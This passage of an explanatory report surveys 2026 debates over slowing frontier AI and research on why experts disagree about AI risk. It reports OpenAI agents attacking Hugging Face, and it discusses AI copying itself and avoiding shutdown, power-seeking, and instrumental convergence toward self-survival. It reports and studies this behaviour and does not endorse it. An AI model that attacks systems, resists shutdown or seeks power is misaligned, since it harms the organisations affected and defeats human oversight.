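A survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) came closer to asking about the trade-off. Its respondents work on US national security, and many had served in the Defense or State Department, as IST's *AI and the Future of National Security* shows. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61 percent put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for US leadership. This suggests that most of them think the risk has already reached the most they would accept to stay ahead. They answered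 before the summer's security incidents.

### Slowing down together

Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that Anthropic argued in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily halt work on the most advanced AI. On 28 July, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Signatories included the head of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), OpenAI's head of research, and the chief scientist at Meta AI. The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* describes the petition as asking for help to slow the release of advanced models. In the petition itself, the signatories more modestly ask Washington to back joint work between countries on tools and rules for controlling how fast automated AI development goes, which someone could support without wanting a slowdown now.

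The signatories rely on the self-improvement argument. They think their companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results.

Amodei went further in his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them and coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate as well. But he would limit the coordination to democracies, excluding China, according to the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal. He would hold China back with stricter export controls on advanced chips and better protection against Chinese companies copying Western models. The plan therefore relies on a lead over China, which the participants could use up by slowing down. It differs from a worldwide agreement, and it is hard to imagine China's government signing it. China calls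 the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

Companies also need the government because of competition law. The Russian newspaper Kommersant points out that if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to slow down, it could look like illegal collusion. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not sign the petition, but he said on the day it came out that the industry might have to slow down. He wanted to avoid this feeling like collusion or "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

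Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks this is not enough. He says the companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination and could simply stop on their own, SMARTmania reports. OpenAI has stopped some of its work before. It paused testing after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and in September it paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press. But these were temporary responses to security failures. A company that stopped for years would lose customers, investors and probably many of its researchers to competitors, and the race might continue almost as fast without it. Irving is right that a company can choose to stop, but if only one did, it might not do much to reduce the danger he is worried about.

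### Calls to stop or wait

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since long before ChatGPT, wants no one to build superintelligence with today's methods. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that doing so "would go catastrophically wrong" because nobody knows how to do it safely.

A bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban AI that surpasses human cognition and can resist attempts to shut it down. It would also halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator set safety rules. In a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 68 percent of all respondents and 63 percent of Republicans supported the bill, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. But a US law alone would not stop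 anyone from building superintelligence in another country.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, expects superintelligence to come eventually but wants to delay it until 2040 so that the world has time to prepare. That is about 13 years later than Kokotajlo's own forecast.

### Reasons not to slow down

The Trump administration's main reason for not slowing AI development is China. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September. He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In the AP-NORC poll, fewer than half of Americans (45 percent) were worried about losing the AI race to other countries, including 63 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats.

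Bessent's argument is strong against a pause by the United States alone, but it hardly applies to an agreement that binds both countries. It also depends on whoever is ahead being able to control the AI they build, because otherwise being first would be no protection.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that the industry has no need to slow down together. He gave the example of Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports. His argument works for flaws that a company can find and fix before a release, but it is less convincing for the danger in the petition, where competition leaves companies too little time to find them.

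Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks people overstate the risk of an AI takeover. He told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will filter most of the information people see. Rules strict enough to slow the whole field could leave a few large companies or governments in charge of it. Researchers who are much more worried about AI share part of this concern. Of the 25 Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But the concerns they raised most often included concentrated power and secret AI progress, and some thought certain remedies might be worse than the problem.

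Others distrust the companies' motives. Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei published his essay, and some investors accused the company of trying to secure its position through regulation. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, told the companies to stop pretending that their reasons were purely altruistic, since they could be liable for enormous damages if their AI carried out a major cyberattack. A slowdown could be a good idea even if both accusations are true. If the companies fear liability, that is a fairly good reason to believe they take the danger seriously.

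### What each position has to assume

| Position | Checking that others comply | China | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" petition | Possible, once someone develops the tools | Would join an international effort | Acceptable if AI is outrunning control |
| Amodei's essay | Possible with evaluators inside companies | Stays behind because of chip controls | Small while the lead lasts |
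| Ban on superintelligence | Reliable enough to enforce a ban | Accepts the ban or can't build it alone | Far smaller than the risk |
| Trump administration | Not reliable enough to depend on | Won't pause | Losing the lead is worse than any risk of going fast |
| Zuckerberg | Unnecessary, as each company judges its own models | No special role | Fine for one model, too high for the industry |

These assumptions matter more than whether someone is generally optimistic about AI. Suppose *p* is the chance that every major developer really slows down. If they all do, a delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by *d* percentage points. If they don't, a careless or hostile rival takes the lead, which is as bad as raising the chance of catastrophe by *e* points. Finally, *c* is the cost of waiting for AI's benefits, in the same units. Slowing down is then worthwhile if

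$$p\,d > (1-p)\,e + c$$

To get a rough value for *c*, suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths worldwide each year. A one-year delay would then mean 6 million more deaths, the same expected number as a 0.07 percent chance of killing all 8.3 billion people alive today. If *d* and *e* are both 1 point, slowing down is worthwhile when the chance that everyone complies is above 54 percent. If falling behind is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 77 percent. If *e* is still 1 point but AI would prevent half of all deaths, the threshold is 68 percent.

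The numbers are invented, but they show why people argue so much about verification. With perfect compliance, and at the lower estimate of AI's benefits, even the AI Futures Project's 13-year delay would need to reduce the risk by only about 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. With no compliance, no delay is worthwhile, however dangerous AI is. The calculation doesn't address LeCun's objection, which is about the power needed to make everyone comply.

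Compliance with a slowdown would be hard to check. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) mentions an expert who thinks a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Satellites can photograph missile silos and large data centers, but they can't show whether the chips inside a data center are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors could check how the chips are being used, but only if the company or country let them in.

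### What governments and companies have done

By early October 2026, governments had mostly chosen measures that don't require anyone to slow down. Trump had signed an order in June setting up voluntary testing of advanced models, and had also tried to limit regulation by individual states. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reports. A few days later he named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. In Europe, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen invited the leading AI companies to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to pace development.

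The US government has nevertheless delayed AI releases when it wanted to. Earlier in 2026, it cited national security to block new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies complied until it reversed the orders. But a company can still use an unreleased model for its own research, so blocking releases would do little to prevent an intelligence explosion.

The United States and China also agreed in late September to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. This is far from an agreement with inspections, but CFR's experts considered this route the most likely to lead to one. Amodei and Altman both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. If outsiders learn to measure the pace of AI research at willing companies, checks for companies that don't cooperate will be easier to design.

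### Preparing for any pace

Governments can act before this argument is settled. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) recommends that they find out more about how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to steer or constrain an intelligence explosion, and help society adapt to its effects. Independent audits, which Kokotajlo and Narayanan both support, would help with the first. Better information and help with adapting would be useful even if progress turned out to be slow. Ways to steer or constrain an explosion would give governments the option of a slowdown without committing them to one.

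Uncertainty about the pace of AI development is a reason to prepare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that not knowing how far AI will speed up its own development creates "extreme planning challenges" for policymakers. A government that waits until the pace is clear may have little time left to train inspectors or pass laws. Few of CFR's experts expect governments to keep up in any case.

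But better institutions take years to build, so they are not a neutral compromise. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2040 can reasonably want governments to strengthen institutions first and decide about the pace of AI development later, while someone who expects it next year will think that only a slowdown can give governments enough time to strengthen them.

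## Why do experts who see the same evidence disagree?

Someone who expects superintelligence next year and someone who expects it in 2040 may well have studied the same papers and charts. Better data won't necessarily make them agree. Forecasts vary partly because each expert is unsure of the answer and partly because experts differ from one another, and new evidence can reduce one kind of variation without reducing the other.

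For LEAP's first three waves, in 2025, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49 percent of the variation in experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and 51 percent to disagreement between experts.

Suppose Anna and Ben forecast what share of work hours AI will assist in 2030. Anna thinks 10 and 30 percent are equally likely, so her average is 20 percent. Ben thinks 30 and 50 percent are equally likely, so his average is 40. Statisticians measure variation by squaring distances from an average. Each person's two possibilities lie 10 points from that person's average, which gives an uncertainty of 10², or 100. The two averages lie 10 points from their midpoint of 30 percent, so the disagreement is also 100:

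$$\underbrace{10^2}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{10^2}_{\text{disagreement}} = 200$$

Suppose better data on businesses lets Anna narrow her forecast to 18 or 22 percent and Ben narrow his to 38 or 42. Uncertainty falls from 100 to 4, but disagreement stays at 100 and makes up 96 percent of the remaining total. This could happen if the data show how many firms have bought AI tools, which both were unsure about, but not how much employees will use them, which they disagree about.

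LEAP's real forecasts for this question look similar. The middle half of the median expert's forecast ran from 9 to 28 percent of work hours. Combining all the experts' forecasts widens that range only to between 7 and 35 percent, because much of the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty. Experts disagreed more about sales of AI-discovered drugs. Disagreement made up 59 percent of the variation in their forecasts for 2030 and 52 percent for 2040. The share fell because individual experts' uncertainty grew faster than the differences between experts.

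Experts can also disagree even when they give the same probability. One might put a risk at 10 percent because there is strong evidence against it, and another because there is hardly any evidence either way. A single new finding could completely change the second expert's estimate but barely change the first's. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that policymakers ask separately how strong the evidence is for a risk and how strong it is against it.

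### Attempts to argue it out

The mathematician Robert Aumann showed that perfectly rational people who start from identical assumptions must assign the same probability to a claim once they know each other's conclusions, and know that they know them. Each would treat the other's opinion as evidence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes this result but gives reasons to doubt that it applies in practice, mainly that real people rarely start from identical assumptions.

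The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tried to get experts to persuade one another. Its 2022 tournament rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. AI specialists and superforecasters did not persuade each other much. The median AI specialist's final estimates were a 12 percent chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 percent chance that it causes human extinction. The median superforecaster's were 2.13 and 0.38 percent.

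Superforecasters and specialists often agreed about the next few years, and their forecasts turned out to be about equally accurate. Where they differed, both were sometimes wrong. For example, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and specialists expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025.

Some readers thought the tournament had been a poor test. In July 2023, Scott Alexander wrote that he suspected many participants had never properly encountered the arguments for extinction risk, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had already run a smaller and more intensive project that April and May, which they describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

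The project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament. The other eleven participants worked on AI safety or knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people or almost no world economy for at least a million years.

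Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's views. The table gives the median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
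| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one of several terrible outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

By the end, the two groups' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe still didn't overlap. The highest estimate among the sceptics was 2 percent, and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4 percent. Estimates moved little, and mostly for reasons other than the debate. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

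Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason they disagree. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and its list closely matched the other group's own. But people can repeat an argument accurately without grasping why others find it convincing. Three of the eleven concerned participants were also dissatisfied with the sceptics, and some people complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

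The organisers also picked people who disagreed strongly, and people with moderate views might have moved more. But large changes in belief seem to be uncommon in adversarial collaborations generally. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scholars who had taken part in one were asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34 percent said yes, 24 percent said no and 41 percent said it was complicated. Those scholars could often run a study together to test their theories, which isn't possible for human extinction.

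### What would change their minds?

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants to look for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. The participants and organisers suggested about 250, and the participants made forecasts on the best 33.

One of the questions whose answer would most reduce disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown without human help. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 percent.

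Big improvements are mathematically hard to find. If forecasters expect new evidence to move their estimate in one direction on average, they should move it now. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can therefore assign at most a 10 percent chance to learning something that would raise that estimate to 1 percent.

For the same reason, an answer is likely to narrow the gap only if the two people expect different answers. Suppose Anna puts the risk at 25 percent and Ben puts it at 1 percent. Anna thinks there is a 60 percent chance that testers will find the dangerous abilities. She would go up to 30 percent if they do and down to 17.5 if they don't. Ben sees a 20 percent chance, and would go to 3 percent or 0.5 percent. Their gap is now 24 points. It would grow to 27 if testers find the abilities and shrink to 17 if they don't. If the true chance is halfway between their estimates, at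 40 percent, the average gap afterwards is

$$0.4 \times 27 + 0.6 \times 17 = 21$$

The question matters to both Anna and Ben, and they disagree about its likely answer, yet learning the answer removes only an eighth of their disagreement on average. If they had agreed on the chance of finding the abilities, the average gap would have stayed at 24 points, as long as Ben's estimate remained below Anna's.

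Rosenberg and colleagues also found that different developments would change the two groups' minds. The concerned group would respond most to progress in alignment research, while the sceptics would respond to lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many of the usual milestones in AI ability, which are the subject of much of the public debate, would hardly have changed either group's views.

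The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came closer to a real example of AI seeking power, but a sceptic could reasonably see it as only a security failure.

### Different starting assumptions

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises in arguments about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. This helps narrow down what the 22 participants disagreed about. All of them used the same definition of catastrophe, and both groups thought AI would very probably surpass people at nearly all mental work by 2100. They don't seem to have differed much morally either. One sceptic wrote that a 1 percent chance and a 25 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity are both "too damn high", and so call for the same policies.

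The experts disagreed mostly about causes and timing. They differed on whether AI systems would commonly develop goals that threaten people, whether killing everyone would be difficult even for a very advanced AI, how well society would respond, and how soon AI would far surpass people in every way that matters.

The groups reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to other species, such as large mammals on most continents, after a more intelligent species arrived. Both starting points are defensible, and no fact about today's AI shows which is better.

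People who start with different assumptions can continue to disagree even when they agree about what new evidence means. Suppose Ben gives a 10 percent chance that AI will transform the world quickly and Anna gives 50 percent. They then see a result that both think is three times as likely if a rapid transformation is coming than if it isn't. Ben's estimate rises to 25 percent (his odds go from 1:9 to 3:9), and Anna's rises to 75 percent (from 1:1 to 3:1). The gap between them has grown from 40 to 50 percentage points.

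After four independent results of the same strength, Ben's and Anna's estimates would be close together, at 90 and 99 percent. If experts disagreed only because they started from different estimates, their forecasts should therefore converge as results come in, although they might move apart first.

Experts also differ on which outcome they think needs explaining. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, written by someone worried about AI, argues that many machine learning researchers assume things will go well until they see overwhelming evidence to the contrary. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct by 2100, while the concerned group said that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Breaking any outcome into more steps makes it look less likely, so much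 of the disagreement may come from which outcome each group breaks into steps.

The 1,000-year forecasts suggest that much of the disagreement is about speed. The concerned group put most of its probability of terrible outcomes before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs across the whole period. But the 1,000-year forecasts cover more outcomes than the 2100 forecasts, including a lasting fall in people's well-being. Nobody has a record of forecasting 1,000 years ahead either, so these forecasts are better evidence of how the participants think than of what will happen.

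### Trust in trend lines

In the example, Anna and Ben agree about how much each result counts, but real experts often don't. Murphy and colleagues quote one LEAP expert who thought that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release gave no reason to expect rapid progress in the next five. Another called progress over about the same period "qualitatively immense" and thought the next five years could produce highly autonomous systems. One wrote of a wide consensus that AI is evolving rapidly, while another called the rapid scenario "unhinged".

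Some of the disagreement depends on whether experts trust that a rising trend on a chart will continue. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, who read a short passage about AI and could say what they found implausible in it. One objected that the writers "extrapolate naively from a graph", and added that anyone who could predict the future this way would be rich from the stock market.

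People who distrust charts of AI progress usually rely on other trends. METR's time horizon has doubled every four to seven months, depending on the period, while the US economy doubles about every 29 years at its recent growth rate of 2.4 percent a year. People who extend the first trend expect enormous changes soon, while those who extend the second expect the 2030s to look fairly familiar. Both trends are real, but neither can settle whether better AI will eventually speed up the economy or whether slow economic change will limit what AI can do, and this is where the experts disagree.

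The participants in the adversarial collaboration also gave different weight to theory. The concerned group was more willing to trust an argument with several logical steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in forecasting and wanted evidence from actual events. The two groups disagree about what counts as evidence, so they would still differ even if they had identical information.

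### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Field's simpler explanation is that many experts doubt the danger because they don't know the research on it. The survey covered four ideas from AI safety, including *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to seek the same useful things, such as resources and their own survival. Of the respondents, 63 percent had never heard of this idea or knew only its name, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well.

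Field found that respondents' beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and thought that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that the risk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Among respondents who were familiar with *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising AI that is more capable than people, only 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of everyone else.

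Knowing about instrumental convergence had a weak negative correlation (−0.23) with thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks. Knowledge of the idea therefore accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief (0.23 squared). The cause could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

Teaching people the arguments doesn't seem to change their views much either. Field gave each respondent one of four passages, ranging from a warning by Stuart Russell to a news article that didn't mention AGI, and none clearly changed their views. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration read far more and talked to specialists from organisations including DeepMind, but their views barely changed. In ESPAI, researchers who had hardly thought about the subject were about as worried as the rest.

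A talk at Harvard in March 2026 did make many newcomers more worried about existential risk from AI. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, nine of the 15 people who had known little about the topic raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Before the talk, people who knew more about the topic hadn't been noticeably more worried than the others. The speaker, Nate Soares, co-wrote the study, and everyone had chosen to come, so the results may not apply to AI researchers. But they suggest that hearing the arguments for the first time can have an effect that wears off as people learn more, which would explain why unfamiliarity matters so little among experts.

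### Profession, selection and money

An expert's profession is a poor guide to their forecasts. On LEAP, differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists were small and rarely statistically significant.

Experts who work on AI safety take catastrophic risks much more seriously than other experts do. Field asked respondents to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that people overstate these risks. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, but the difference is too large to ignore. It probably comes more from how people choose their jobs than from what they learn in them, since few people would spend a career on a danger they don't believe in.

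Friends and colleagues may then strengthen the views that brought them together. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information, but they can't rule out conformity.

Financial interest is the most popular explanation and one of the hardest to test, but it is probably not the main cause of disagreement. If it were, LEAP's industry experts, who include technical staff at the leading AI companies, should be far more optimistic about progress than its academics, and they aren't. Financial interest could still influence the leaders of AI companies, who expect much faster progress than LEAP's median expert, because they have larger stakes and speak in public to investors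 and customers.

Critics also distrust the other side's funders. AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds and from other donors who have supported campaigns about existential risk. Scientific American reports that some researchers think this may have influenced how AI Impacts words its questions about existential risk. Open Philanthropy, another funder concerned about AI risk, paid for the adversarial collaboration, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants. But Open Philanthropy also helped pay for LEAP, whose experts expect much slower progress than the companies do, so funding from worried donors doesn't guarantee alarming answers, though it can affect which questions researchers ask.

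None of these explanations accounts for much of the disagreement on its own. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. Different definitions of AGI explain some of the disagreement, but a substantial part remains when everyone uses the same definition.

### What two opposing camps accept

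In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project rejects six of Narayanan and Kapoor's main claims, including that AI progress has strict "speed limits" and that control without alignment is enough to manage the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. Yet the two teams wrote a joint text in November 2025 that makes their disagreement look narrower.

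Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* uses the term *strong AGI* for AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best people, and can do almost everything they do faster and more cheaply. Until strong AGI exists, both teams expect AI to behave like a normal technology. They expect people whose tasks AI takes over to mostly move to other tasks, and businesses to adopt AI gradually. Both teams agree that if companies build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the results would not be normal at all.

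They also agree that nobody should give today's AI independent control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centers. Both think that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments need enough expertise to notice one.

| What to watch | The *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of strong AGI | Median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon; if it comes within a decade, their view has failed |
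| AI that fully automates AI research | Progress speeds up dramatically | Progress may still have to wait for real-world data |
| Absurd failures at simple tasks, such as booking a flight | Plausibly fixed within five years, probably within ten | Likely to take much longer |
| Top scores on tests of AI research skills | Important evidence that automated research is close | Weak evidence that AI can do the job itself |

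Most of these differences won't show up for years, the same problem Rosenberg and colleagues had with their cruxes. Even striking news that seems to favor *AI 2027* can fit both views. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they used to, but both teams had already said that automating parts of AI research would speed up progress somewhat, until the parts that people still do hold it back.

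The teams disagree about where strong AGI could come from. According to Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor see strong AGI as a property of an AI system together with its surroundings, so an impressive laboratory result would persuade Kokotajlo long before it persuaded them.

One test has a closer deadline. According to a contributor to the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. But whether an assistant passes this test depends on how many mistakes it can make and still count as working.

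Both teams said in the joint text that they were developing measures to distinguish between their two predicted futures before either arrives. The rate at which AI agents fail badly at ordinary errands would be a good first measure, because each team has said roughly how long it expects those failures to last, and researchers can count them without a theory of superintelligence.
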